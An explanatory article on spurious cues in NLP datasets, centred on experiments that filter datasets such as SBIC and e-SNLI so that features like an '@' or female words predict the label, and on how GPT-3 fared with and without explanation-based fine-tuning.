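# Realistic spurious cues built for individual NLP datasets

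## What a spurious cue is and how one gets into a dataset

In machine learning, a spurious cue is an input feature that correlates with the correct answer in a dataset but does not determine it. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) worry about such cues because a model that has learned one can do well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Some researchers search published datasets for cues. Others create a cue, train a model on the altered data and see how it behaves. They usually create the cue by adding an artificial token (a word or symbol that the model reads as a unit) to the texts. A smaller line of work creates dataset-specific cues by taking a feature that one dataset's texts already contain, such as usernames in social media posts or words for women in image captions, and making it predict the answer.

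### An "@" that predicts "offensive"

SBIC is a collection of social media posts that human annotators have labelled "offensive" or "not offensive". As with many such datasets, researchers also use it as a benchmark, comparing models by the share of labels each one gets right on posts held back for testing. In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) assembled a training set from SBIC in which every offensive post contains an "@" and no inoffensive post does. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on it. In fine-tuning, a model that has already learned from a huge amount of general text learns one task from a small number of labelled examples, here 1,000.

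The fine-tuned model then read a message telling @AnonymousCookie that the writer couldn't wait for the new *Planet of the Apes*. It answered "offensive".

The "@" in a username is a spurious cue because mentioning somebody doesn't make a post offensive; friendly posts mention people too. GPT-3 may well have learned to answer "offensive" whenever an "@" appeared, and if so, it learned a shortcut. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that a model has learned from its training data and that one would not expect to hold if the data shifted slightly. Cues are features of the texts, so a dataset can contain many that a given model never turns into shortcuts.

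Whether anyone notices a shortcut depends on the test set. A model that has learned only the username rule gets every test post right if the test posts come from the same skewed selection as the training posts. Ludan and colleagues instead used an unskewed test set of 500 posts sampled from the original data, half of them offensive. Usernames appear in both offensive and inoffensive posts there, so the rule does about as well as chance. On an anti-test set, where the experimenter has fully reversed the correlation so that "@" appears in the inoffensive posts instead, the rule gets every post wrong.

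Standard tests in NLP have long hidden the problem. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, point out that benchmark test sets usually come from the same distribution as the training sets and therefore share their biases. They cite a drop in accuracy of more than 20% for BERT-base, a small language model that Google released in 2018, when it is tested on language-understanding data from a different distribution.

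To say how strongly a cue predicts a label, researchers often use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables. Let *a* be the number of offensive posts with an "@", *b* the inoffensive posts with one, *c* the offensive posts without, and *d* the inoffensive posts without. Then

MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

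which runs from −1 to 1. In the skewed training set *b* and *c* are zero and the MCC is 1. In a sample of 1,000 SBIC posts that nobody had filtered, Ludan and colleagues measured −0.068, so usernames were, if anything, slightly more common in the inoffensive posts. The same formula works with the model's answers in place of the true labels, and the result is the prediction-feature correlation. A model that follows the username rule scores 1 on any test set. One that labels every post correctly scores whatever the true labels do, which for a sample like this one is close to zero.

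### Natural language inference

Many experiments on spurious cues use another task, natural language inference (NLI). The model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies how they relate. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) defines the three labels by truth values. When the premise is true, the label is entailment if the hypothesis must also be true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either.

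Crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote the hypotheses in two widely used NLI datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. According to *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018), a worker saw a premise, such as an image caption, and wrote three sentences: one that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true. In one SNLI caption, a woman selling bamboo sticks talks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on the dock, the neutral one is that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradictory one is that she is *not* taking money for any of them.

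Negating something is a quick way to write a false sentence, so words such as "not", "nobody", "never" and "nothing" are common in the contradictions. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses a MultiNLI training set of 206,175 pairs, of which only 1,521 are entailments with a negation word. Gururangan and colleagues call patterns of this kind annotation artefacts. A model that relies on this pattern will conclude that "I love dogs" contradicts "I don't love cats", an example from *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019).

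Unlike the username, negation is a spurious cue that affects meaning, and deleting "not" from a hypothesis can change the correct label. The spurious part is the rule that a negation word is enough to determine the label, whatever the premise says. Gururangan and colleagues similarly say that the artefacts in their data don't make any single example incorrect, and that the problem is the mix of examples. "Spurious" therefore describes a correlation across a dataset, and someone who reads the examples one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

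### Sorting cues by two questions

For any cue, it helps to ask whether the feature occurs in the original texts, and whether its correlation with the label occurs in the original dataset or an experimenter induced it.

| Feature in the original texts? | Correlation in the original dataset? | Kind of cue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Annotation artefact | Negation words in NLI hypotheses |
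| Yes | No | Filtered cue | "@" in SBIC posts |
| No | No | Inserted cue | A made-up token in front of the hypothesis, with a different token for each label |
| No | Yes | None | None |

An experimenter makes a filtered cue predictive by keeping some examples and dropping others, without changing their wording. Inserting a cue requires changing the texts.

The last row has to stay empty. If no text contains the feature, *a* and *b* in the formula above are both zero, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. A feature can correlate with the label only if it varies from text to text.

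The second question doesn't always have a clear yes-or-no answer. Ludan and colleagues also filtered SBIC by length, so that all the offensive posts in the training set were longer than the median. In the unfiltered sample, offensive posts tended to be shorter (MCC = −0.226). The length filter therefore reversed a modest existing correlation, whereas the "@" filter started from almost no correlation. Both still count as filtered cues because the experimenter created the correlation that the model learns from.

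### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of spurious cues slide between four different claims, and each calls for its own kind of study.

1. *A model can learn the cue when the cue predicts the label.* Experiments with constructed cues, whether filtered or inserted, test this.
2. *The released dataset contains the correlation.* Counting is enough here. A partial-input baseline also helps: this is a model that gets only part of the input, say the hypothesis without the premise, and if it beats chance then that part gives something away, even if nobody can yet name the cue.
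3. *A model trained or tested on that dataset uses the cue.* To show this, a researcher has to examine the model, for example by editing the cue out of a text in a way that preserves the right answer and seeing whether the prediction moves.
4. *The benchmark score is inflated as a result.* This takes a comparison between the reported score and the score the model gets where the cue is of no help.

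The username experiment supports only the claim about what a model can learn. Even if GPT-3 learned the username rule perfectly, the experiment gives no reason to think that any model's published SBIC score depends on usernames, because the original correlation in SBIC is weak and in the opposite direction. The claim "GPT-3 relies on usernames to detect offensive posts" would be true only for a training set created for the experiment.

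A correlation between a word and a label in a dataset doesn't establish that a model trained on that dataset uses the word to predict the label. In MultiNLI the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction, meaning that the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high with the word as without it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, observe that this figure alone doesn't show whether a BERT model trained on MultiNLI relies on "never". They tested ten surface features that predicted a label in the data by editing the text, and confirmed that BERT used nine of them and that RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, used six. Only BERT used certain features tied to contradiction. Counting words in the dataset could not have revealed this difference, because both models were trained on the same data.

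Inferring inflated scores from models' use of artefacts is a smaller step than inferring use from the artefacts' presence, but it still needs evidence. Gururangan and colleagues distinguish the presence of artefacts, their use by models and the inflation of scores, and they call inflation a corollary of use because artefacts alone can solve large portions of the test set. That seems a little hasty. A model may use a cue on examples it would have got right anyway, which adds nothing to its score, and examples on which the cue fails may be harder for other reasons. They did support the claim with separate scores for examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, which is the kind of comparison it needs.

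Spurious cues threaten a benchmark's validity when they inflate scores. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two reasons to care about a task. Some tasks, like transcribing speech, are useful in themselves, and a benchmark for one of them needs data that resemble what a system would meet in use. Other tasks stand in for a human capability, such as understanding language, and researchers then have to show that success on the task depends on that capability. If a model can get a high NLI score by spotting the word "nobody", its success doesn't depend on understanding language, even if every label in the dataset is correct.

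### Why researchers construct cues

Released datasets already contain many spurious cues, but researchers build their own mainly so that they know which cue a model relies on. Bastings and colleagues wanted to evaluate salience methods, which score each word of a text by its importance to a classifier's decision. Nobody can evaluate them properly on ordinary data, because nobody knows which words the classifier relied on. So the team inserted tokens that never occur in the original datasets and made those tokens determine the label. Models trained on the altered data scored at least 99.7% on test sets in which the tokens determined the answer, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, or chance, on the same sets. The first group must have relied on the tokens, so a salience method that failed to rank them at the top was wrong.

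The experimenter also controls how strong the cue is. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) puts one of three tokens before each hypothesis. With probability *p* it is the token that stands for the true label, and otherwise it is picked at random from the three. The token therefore matches the true label in *p* + (1 − *p*)/3 of cases, which is all of them when *p* is 1, two-thirds when *p* is 0.5, and one-third, or chance, when *p* is 0. With filtering, the experimenter adjusts the correlation by choosing how many offensive posts without an "@", and inoffensive posts with one, to include.

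A researcher who studies an annotation artefact can't control its strength or isolate it from the dataset's other artefacts, and usually has no copy of the dataset without it to use as a baseline. With a constructed cue, creating a baseline takes little extra work. Ludan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on a skewed and an unskewed sample of the same posts and compared accuracy on one test set.

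Inserted tokens are commonly criticized as too crude to tell us much. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) call the usual letters, punctuation marks and words at the start or end of a text "unrealistically explicit and overly simple". They argue that such cues are easy to detect and unlikely to affect sophisticated language models, so experiments with them leave open how models respond to subtler cues such as writing style or subject matter. Bastings and colleagues had earlier been less critical. They consider a single token the simplest cue that is still realistic, citing NLI models that over-rely on negation and toxicity classifiers that react to words for social identities.

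Simplicity alone does not seem to be a good objection to a made-up token, since cues from real data can be just as simple. "Never" is one word and "@" is one character. A better objection is that a made-up token has no ordinary use in the texts, so it appears only as a signal for the label. Filtering for a natural cue avoids this problem but gives less control, because posts with usernames may also differ from other posts in tone or topic, and those differences enter the training set along with the "@". The correlation can also be artificially strong even when the feature is natural. The MCC for "@" went from −0.068 in the original sample to 1 in the skewed training set, and Ludan and colleagues list as a limitation that training sets built this way may not reflect how strong the cues are in the real world.

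## Filtering a dataset to turn one of its own features into a cue

The username experiment comes from an appendix. Ludan and colleagues mainly tested whether a model relies less on spurious cues if it learns to write out a reason before each answer. They compared this explanation-based fine-tuning with standard fine-tuning, in which the model learns to give only the answer. The comparison required explanations written by people, so they chose four datasets that include them. In the main experiments, they used the same four generic cues, such as text length, in every dataset. The appendix adds one more cue per dataset, to simulate "realistic cues that can naturally appear" in it.

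### Four datasets and a cue for each

In the CREAK dataset, a model has to judge whether claims about people, places and things are true. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked each crowd worker to choose one of five entities and write a claim about it, without giving them a source text to copy. One true claim is that Harry Potter can teach classes on how to fly on a broomstick.

The cue for CREAK is high perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. If the model gives the *n* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each one calculated from the words before it, then

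perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

so a text in which every word had a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50. Ludan and colleagues calculated it with GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and counted the cue as present when a claim's perplexity was above the median. They don't say why they picked perplexity. One might guess that false claims put together words that seldom go together, which would make perplexity a plausible giveaway.

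The second dataset, e-SNLI (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), adds crowd workers' explanations of each label to the SNLI sentence pairs. In one premise, a child laughs in a swing while a dark-haired woman stands behind her. The hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The label is neutral because the woman needn't be the child's mother. Ludan and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single label, so their model only had to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

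Their cue is a word in the premise for a woman or girl, such as "woman", "women", "girl" or "lady". The swing caption contains one. Such words are unsurprisingly frequent, since SNLI's premises come from a collection of image captions, according to *NILE* (2020), and captions often describe the people in a picture.

To test common sense, the ComVE dataset uses pairs of statements that differ by only a few words. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 4*, had crowd workers write the pairs so that only one statement in each makes sense. Ludan and colleagues asked the model which statement makes more sense. The point where the statements diverge is an obvious feature to use because they are otherwise so alike. The cue is present if the first word that differs is a noun. A pair about a woman who jumps into a pool in either her "snowsuit" or her "swimsuit" has the cue. A pair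 in which John puts either a turkey or an elephant into a fridge does not, because "a" and "an" differ before the nouns do.

SBIC, the dataset of offensive and inoffensive posts, comes from *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019), which collected 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate communities such as Stormfront and Gab. One post labeled "offensive" tells @TheHout that women shouldn't be sports announcers. The cue is any "@" in the post, which Ludan and colleagues take as a sign that the author may be tagging or answering somebody.

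The generic cues are as follows.

| Generic cue | Present when |
|---|---|
| Sentence length | The input has more characters than the median training input |
| Present tense | The first verb is in the present tense |
| Plural noun | The first noun is plural |
| Embedding cluster | The input falls into the first of two groups of similar texts |

Ludan and colleagues used a part-of-speech tagger for the present tense and plural noun cues, and for the swapped word in ComVE. The tagger labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the embedding cluster cue, the Sentence-BERT model turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering algorithm then split the training texts into two groups with similar embeddings. Which group counts as the first is arbitrary. People would find this cue harder to spot than the other three.

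All eight are filtered cues, since the texts already have these features. The distinction between "generic" and "dataset-specific" cues is blurry and reflects how the researchers came up with them. Every text has a perplexity, just as it has a length, so the CREAK cue would work equally well in the other datasets. The embedding cluster is arguably more specific, because the algorithm derives the two groups from the dataset's own texts.

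### Keeping two cells out of four

The filter starts from a table with two rows and two columns, which sorts all the available training examples by label and by feature. For SBIC it looks like this:

| | "@" in the post | No "@" in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | Keep 500 | Drop |
| Inoffensive | Drop | Keep 500 |

The result is a skewed training set of 1,000 posts. In the other datasets, the cue goes with the label "true" (CREAK), "entailed" (e-SNLI), or "the first sentence makes more sense" (ComVE).

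Recognizing offensive posts and looking for an "@" work equally well on this set. The two rules give different results only on the unskewed test set.

Ludan and colleagues also drew an unskewed training set of 1,000 examples for each dataset. They describe these sets as samples from the natural distribution, adjusted to have equal numbers of the two labels. The adjustment is considerable for SNLI, where only about a third of the pairs are entailments, but within each label the sample should look like the original data.

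The filter can also produce weaker correlations, if the experimenter lets some examples from the dropped cells back in. In the MCC formula, the two kept cells are *a* and *d*, and the two dropped cells are *b* and *c*. With 500, 0, 0 and 500 posts as *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the MCC is

(500 × 500 − 0 × 0) / √(500 × 500 × 500 × 500) = 250,000 / 250,000 = 1.0

If the experimenter swaps 50 posts in each row for posts from the dropped cell, the counts are 450, 50, 50 and 450, and

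(450 × 450 − 50 × 50) / √(500 × 500 × 500 × 500) = 200,000 / 250,000 = 0.8

In a symmetrical table like this one, the MCC is 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the share of examples in which the cue and the label agree. At an MCC of 0.8, the username rule is right on about 90% of the 1,000 training posts and wrong on about 100. Following the rule therefore produces errors during training, which it doesn't at an MCC of 1, and training adjusts a model to reduce its errors. At an MCC of 0.2, the rule is right on only 60% of the posts.

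Ludan and colleagues varied the strength this way for one combination of cue and dataset, the embedding cluster in e-SNLI. For their main results they kept the MCC at 1, which they describe as the worst case.

### Measuring reliance on the cue

They used two measures, both on the unskewed test set. For the accuracy drop, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on the skewed training set and another on the unskewed training set:

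accuracy drop = accuracy after skewed training − accuracy after unskewed training

The accuracy drop is usually negative, and a lower value means the skewed training did more harm. With the plural-noun cue in e-SNLI, for example, GPT-3's accuracy was 69.0% after standard fine-tuning on skewed data and 91.6% after unskewed training, an accuracy drop of −22.6 points.

The other measure is the prediction-feature correlation, the MCC between the model's answers and the presence of the cue. In the plural-noun example it was 0.578. Ludan and colleagues count one fine-tuning method as more robust to a cue than another if it both loses less accuracy and has a lower correlation.

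Requiring both makes sense because a model might lose accuracy after skewed training for reasons unrelated to "@". Its training set had no offensive posts without an "@", so it may have lacked some kinds of offensiveness entirely. The correlation between predictions and the feature ties the errors to the cue more directly, though it doesn't show how much harm the cue did.

### The correlations before filtering

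Ludan and colleagues measured how well each feature predicted the label in the unskewed training sets. These are the original correlations, as MCCs:

| Dataset | Dataset-specific cue | Sentence length | Present tense | Plural noun | Embedding cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | −0.004 | 0.056 | −0.010 | 0.006 | −0.008 |
| e-SNLI | −0.059 | −0.114 | −0.004 | 0.007 | 0.062 |
| ComVE | −0.051 | 0.018 | −0.022 | −0.062 | 0.000 |
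| SBIC | −0.068 | −0.226 | 0.135 | 0.112 | 0.378 |

In a sample of 1,000 examples, chance alone often produces an MCC between about −0.06 and 0.06. Three of the four dataset-specific cues are within that range, and the "@" in SBIC is barely outside it. So although the features are natural, the filter created the correlations in the skewed sets. The guess about perplexity in CREAK was wrong, since false claims were no more likely than true ones to have above-median perplexity.

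The way the researchers collected two of the datasets should give a figure near zero. Wang and colleagues decided at random which option in each ComVE item would be correct. Whether the first differing word is a noun depends on the pair and hardly on the order of its two sentences, so it can't predict which sentence makes sense. In SNLI, workers wrote a hypothesis for each of the three labels for the same caption, so a word in the caption can't favour any label. The artefacts that Camburu and colleagues mention, such as "sleeping" in contradictions and "outdoors" in entailments, are all in the hypotheses. Collecting either dataset again by the same procedure would not reproduce the correlation that the filter induces.

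SBIC is the least clean of the four datasets. Ludan and colleagues acknowledge that their unskewed SBIC set is skewed for the embedding cluster cue (MCC 0.378), and they infer that the embeddings of offensive posts cluster together. They don't mention any skew for the other three generic cues in SBIC, although the MCCs for those cues are also well outside the range of chance.

An original correlation of this size makes both measures harder to interpret. A model that labelled every SBIC post correctly, without using any shortcut, would still have a prediction-feature correlation of about 0.378 for the embedding cluster. GPT-3's correlation was 0.430 after standard fine-tuning on the skewed set. This is much weaker evidence of a shortcut than its correlation of 0.595 for the embedding cluster in e-SNLI, where a perfect model's would be about 0.062.

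The accuracy drop has a similar problem. If a test set has equal numbers of both labels, and a share *p* of its texts have the feature, then a model that follows the cue and nothing else has an accuracy of

1/2 + MCC × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where the MCC is the original correlation and the square root is at most 1/2. For the "@" in SBIC this is somewhere between 46.6% and 50%, however many posts have usernames. For the embedding cluster it could be as high as 68.9%, if the two clusters are equally large. GPT-3's accuracy after unskewed training on SBIC was 79.0%, so a model that followed only the cluster cue might lose as little as 10 points, while one that followed only the username cue would lose about 30. It would be a mistake to conclude from the smaller drop that the first model relied less on its cue.

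This is a good reason to prefer features with an original correlation near zero. Unfortunately, such features make less realistic cues, because a cue can inflate scores on an actual benchmark only if its original correlation isn't zero.

### What the filter costs

Filtering can only keep existing examples, which limits the size of the skewed set. The largest set with an MCC of 1 and equal labels has twice as many examples as the smaller of the two kept cells. Onoe and colleagues provide 10,176 training claims, half of them true. If a feature splits these claims at the median and is originally uncorrelated with the label, each cell has about 2,544 claims, enough for a set of 1,000. But a feature that occurs in only 5% of the claims would appear in about 254 true claims, so the set could have at most about 508 examples. SNLI has some 570,000 pairs, so even a feature in 1% of its premises would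 appear in well over 1,000 entailment pairs.

Training set size can also affect the results. Ludan and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with generic cues on 4,000 training examples instead of 1,000. Where the cue predicted the label perfectly, GPT-3 usually lost more accuracy under standard fine-tuning than it had with the smaller set. They also changed the training schedule to save money, so size wasn't the only difference between the runs. When the feature is rare and the dataset is small, an experimenter won't have enough examples to make this comparison.

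Filtering also changes how common the feature is. If the labels are balanced and the MCC is 1, exactly half the training examples must have the cue. Usernames are therefore in 500 of the 1,000 posts in the skewed set, however rare they are in SBIC as a whole. This design doesn't cover cues that are reliable but rare, or frequent but unreliable, as cues in real data may be.

The most serious drawback of filtering is that selecting for one feature also selects for the features correlated with it. In a skewed set with an MCC of 1, the cue and the label agree in every example, so any other feature of the texts correlates with the label exactly as strongly as with the cue.

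Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of posts with an "@" and 30% of posts without one come from Twitter, whether or not they are offensive. In the original data, being a tweet is almost uncorrelated with being offensive, because having an "@" is also almost uncorrelated with it. After filtering, all 500 offensive posts have an "@" and none of the 500 inoffensive posts do, so 300 of the offensive posts are tweets, compared with 150 of the inoffensive ones. The filtering has therefore created a second, unintended cue, with an MCC of about 0.30 between being a tweet and being offensive.

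It isn't clear which features occur with the "@" in SBIC. The obvious candidate is being a reply, since people often start a reply with a username, and replies tend to address one person and depend on what that person wrote. But Sap and colleagues filtered out "@" replies when they took posts from existing Twitter datasets. The post to @TheHout looks like such a reply, so either the filter missed some or this post came from another source.

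The platform a post came from may be more likely to correlate with the username cue. Reddit users normally mention each other with "u/" rather than "@", and more than 10,000 of the SBIC posts come from a single Reddit forum for dark jokes. The filter would therefore drop most of the offensive jokes from that forum. A model fine-tuned on the skewed set would have seen few offensive jokes, so it might miss the ones in the test set even if it ignored usernames completely.

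Something similar probably happens in e-SNLI. A hypothesis entailed by a caption about a woman often also mentions a woman, so the filter should make female words more common in entailed hypotheses as well as in the premises.

### Checking for unintended cues

An experimenter can easily check for some unintended cues by listing other features of the texts, such as length, platform and topic, and calculating each one's MCC with the label in both the unskewed and skewed sets. A feature whose MCC is much higher in the skewed set is an unintended cue. The list is limited to features someone thought of, unless a program that searches for candidate cues automatically adds more. If there are enough examples, the experimenter can then choose posts so that both kept cells have the same mix of platforms and lengths, but this uses up the rare cells even faster.

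If the cue can be deleted, the experimenter can run a more thorough check. They can take only offensive posts, some with usernames and some without, remove the usernames, and train a classifier to guess which posts had one. If it beats chance, the remaining text also predicts whether a post had a username. They can also delete the usernames from the skewed training set and the test set, then fine-tune the model again. Any accuracy drop that remains must come from the other differences between the kept cells. Deletion works well for an "@", less well for "woman", which the experimenter would have to change consistently in both sentences, and not at all for perplexity, which is a property of the whole claim.

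Another useful baseline would be a training set with 250 examples from each of the four cells. It has an MCC of 0, and the cue is as frequent in it as in the skewed set. Comparing the two sets would separate the effect of the correlation from the effect of having so many usernames, which a baseline with the natural username frequency can't do.

### How realistic a filtered cue can be

A cue that occurs in the texts meets a fairly low standard of realism. A stricter standard is whether its correlation with the label could have arisen by accident during data collection. The username cue meets this standard. Sap and colleagues chose several of their sources because the posts there were likely to be offensive, and a team that took its offensive posts from arguments between users and its inoffensive posts from somewhere quieter could easily end up with an "@" that predicts the label. The female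 words in e-SNLI and the swapped nouns in ComVE do not meet it because, as explained above, the collection procedures rule the correlation out. For e-SNLI, a female word in the hypothesis would have been a better choice, since the hypothesis is the sentence the crowd workers wrote.

None of the four is realistic in strength. Onoe and colleagues tested every word in the CREAK training claims for an association with "true" or "false" and found 14 such words in a vocabulary of about 13,000. "And", the most frequent of them, is associated with true claims, while "not" and "only" are associated with false ones. Their test would flag a word as common as "and" once about 55% of the claims containing it had the same label, which corresponds to an MCC of only about 0.05. Cues in other datasets can be much stronger. In a second ComVE task, where the model picks why a statement makes no sense, Wang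 and colleagues found that negative words such as "not" and "cannot" were about three times as common in the correct reasons as in the wrong ones in the training data, which is still far from a perfect correlation.

Cues in released datasets also come in groups. Camburu and colleagues cite the finding that a model which sees only the hypothesis gets 67% of SNLI labels right, compared with about 33% for guessing, presumably by combining many weak cues. Ludan and colleagues suggest further study of settings with several weak cues instead of a single strong one. Filtering can in principle produce such a setting, but each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of cells. Two unrelated cues that each split the CREAK claims in half give eight cells of about 1,270 claims. Four such cues give 32 cells of about 320, and a feature as uncommon as "not", which occurs in 274 claims, would leave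 many cells nearly empty.

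## What GPT-3 did with the four dataset-specific cues

GPT-3 learned two of the four cues and mostly ignored the other two. Ludan and colleagues ran these experiments only on Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). After standard fine-tuning, it scored as follows on the unskewed test sets:

| Dataset | Cue | Accuracy after unskewed training | Accuracy after skewed training | Accuracy drop | Prediction-feature correlation |
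|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | First differing word is a noun | 97.0% | 93.6% | −3.4 | 0.055 |
| CREAK | High perplexity | 84.2% | 80.5% | −3.7 | 0.112 |
| e-SNLI | Female word in the premise | 91.6% | 55.8% | −35.8 | 0.684 |
| SBIC | "@" in the post | 79.0% | 42.6% | −36.4 | 0.991 |

In SBIC, GPT-3's answers had a correlation of 0.991 with the username rule across 500 posts, so they differed from the rule on at most one or two posts. In e-SNLI, GPT-3 followed the female words less strictly, but still lost most of its accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing.

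### Comparison with the generic cues

The next table adds the four generic cues. Each cell gives the accuracy drop, with the prediction-feature correlation in brackets.

| Dataset | Dataset-specific cue | Sentence length | Present tense | Plural noun | Embedding cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | −3.4 (0.055) | −5.6 (0.134) | −3.4 (0.074) | −0.2 (0.060) | −11.4 (0.291) |
| CREAK | −3.7 (0.112) | −23.8 (0.847) | −9.6 (0.305) | −12.0 (0.445) | −15.0 (0.563) |
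| e-SNLI | −35.8 (0.684) | −21.8 (0.467) | −15.6 (0.336) | −22.6 (0.578) | −21.0 (0.595) |
| SBIC | −36.4 (0.991) | −28.6 (0.770) | −0.4 (0.241) | −5.0 (0.047) | −8.4 (0.430) |

The dataset-specific cue hurt GPT-3's performance more than any generic cue in e-SNLI and SBIC, but less than every generic cue in CREAK. In ComVE, it tied with the present-tense cue. Choosing a cue to suit the dataset therefore did not make it consistently stronger or weaker.

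How easy the feature is to detect seems to matter more. A model can detect an "@" or the word "woman" from particular tokens, but to use the ComVE cue, it has to line up two sentences, find the first difference and recognize a noun. Perplexity depends on every word of a claim. However, length isn't a token either, and GPT-3 followed it closely in CREAK. Perplexity's small effect is also a little surprising, because GPT-3 was trained to predict words in general text, and perplexity measures how well such predictions turn out.

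The effect of a cue also depended on the dataset, and none of the five cues did much harm in ComVE. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 scored only 47.6% on ComVE, or 54.0% with ten worked examples in the prompt. It must therefore have learned the task from the 1,000 training examples, and it evidently did so even when it could have used a cue to get them right more easily.

### Why the username model scored below chance

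A model that follows only the usernames can score below 50% on a task with two possible answers because of how the usernames are distributed in the test set. GPT-3's accuracy of 42.6% therefore does not show that it learned offensiveness backwards.

Let *s* be the share of offensive test posts that contain an "@", and *t* the share of inoffensive ones that do. A model that answers "offensive" exactly when it finds an "@" is right on a share *s* of the offensive posts and a share 1 − *t* of the inoffensive ones. Half the posts are offensive, so

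accuracy = (*s* + 1 − *t*)/2 = (1 + *d*)/2

where *d* = *s* − *t*. Ludan and colleagues don't report *d* for the test set, but it can be estimated from the accuracy:

*d* = 2 × 0.426 − 1 = −0.148

Usernames were therefore about 15 percentage points more common in the inoffensive test posts. With 250 posts of each kind, 37 more inoffensive posts than offensive ones contained an "@". GPT-3 did not follow the rule on one or two posts, which could change *d* by less than 0.01.

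This imbalance is larger than the one in the unskewed training sample, where the correlation was −0.068 and the username rule would therefore score between 46.6% and 50%. Chance could explain the gap, which is about 1.5 standard errors if half of all posts contain usernames and about 2 if a fifth do.

The below-chance score doesn't mean this model failed in a worse way than one that scored 50%. The same model would have scored 50% if usernames had been equally common in offensive and non-offensive posts, and above 50% if they had been more common in the offensive ones, even though it would have used the posts' content just as little.

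### Training the model to give a reason first

One CREAK claim is that the crack in the Liberty Bell sets it apart from other famous bells. In explanation-based fine-tuning, the target text for this claim is an explanation that the bell is famous for a large crack in its side, followed by the answer "true". On test examples, the model has to write its own explanation.

Ludan and colleagues hoped that writing reasons would direct the model towards features that people find relevant. The method has the practical advantage that nobody needs to know what the cue is. It gave these results for the dataset-specific cues:

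| Dataset | Accuracy after unskewed training | Accuracy after skewed training | Accuracy drop | Prediction-feature correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 95.6% | 90.4% | −5.2 | 0.097 |
| CREAK | 85.0% | 79.0% | −6.0 | −0.026 |
| e-SNLI | 89.2% | 86.6% | −2.6 | 0.080 |
| SBIC | 75.0% | 38.3% | −36.7 | 0.915 |

In e-SNLI, the explanations almost eliminated GPT-3's use of the shortcut and raised accuracy after skewed training from 55.8% to 86.6%. In ComVE and CREAK, where GPT-3 had hardly used the cue to begin with, they slightly reduced accuracy. In SBIC, the model still followed usernames nearly all the time despite the explanations, and its accuracy was even lower than with standard fine-tuning.

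This makes the paper's opening figure an odd choice. It shows GPT-3, after explanation-based fine-tuning, writing that the friendly post to @AnonymousCookie does not imply anything offensive and giving the right answer. That may well have happened for this post, but with a correlation of 0.915, GPT-3 can have departed from the username rule on at most about 22 of 500 posts.

The 38.3% is hard to explain. Standard fine-tuning followed the rule almost exactly and scored 4.3 points higher, a difference of about 21 posts, so nearly all the departures from the rule would have to be mistakes. Also, neither the 38.3% nor the 80.5% in CREAK is possible with exactly 500 test examples, since each example would be worth 0.2 points. Presumably these two runs used a different number, but Ludan and colleagues don't say so.

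### Is "@" too easy to learn?

Ludan and colleagues suggest that explanations didn't help with the username cue because it is the shallowest of the four. The model only has to detect one token, which makes the cue "surprisingly easy" to pick up.

This fits the results of standard fine-tuning better than it fits the failure of the explanations. The female-words cue is nearly as shallow, since a model needs only a short list of words to detect it. GPT-3 learned that cue, yet explanations brought the correlation down from 0.684 to 0.080. Explanations can also work against a cue that the model has picked up strongly. Sentence length in CREAK had a correlation of 0.847 under standard fine-tuning, the second highest of all twenty combinations of cue and dataset, and explanations cut it to 0.325 and raised accuracy from 60.4% to 80.2%.

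Explanations also failed against sentence length, a cue in SBIC that isn't a token. Accuracy was 50.4% after standard fine-tuning and 53.4% with explanations. The correlation fell from 0.770 to 0.670 in the main results, although another table gives 0.732 and 0.166 for what should be the same runs. Explanations left the correlations for the three smaller GPT-3 models roughly unchanged, between 0.70 and 0.74.

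The problem may lie partly in SBIC. Ludan and colleagues also tested T5-base and BART-base, two much smaller models from Google and Facebook. For both models, explanations lowered the average correlation with the generic cues in ComVE, CREAK and e-SNLI but raised it in SBIC.

A possible reason is that SBIC's explanations add little to the label. The explanation in the opening figure, that the post does not imply anything offensive, only restates the label. If many inoffensive training posts come with such a sentence, a model can use the "@" to decide which kind of explanation to write and then copy the answer from it. An e-SNLI explanation more often has to mention the content of the two sentences. Nobody seems to have tested this guess, but one could do so by giving the inoffensive SBIC posts more specific explanations and retraining the model.

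### Irrelevant and machine-written explanations

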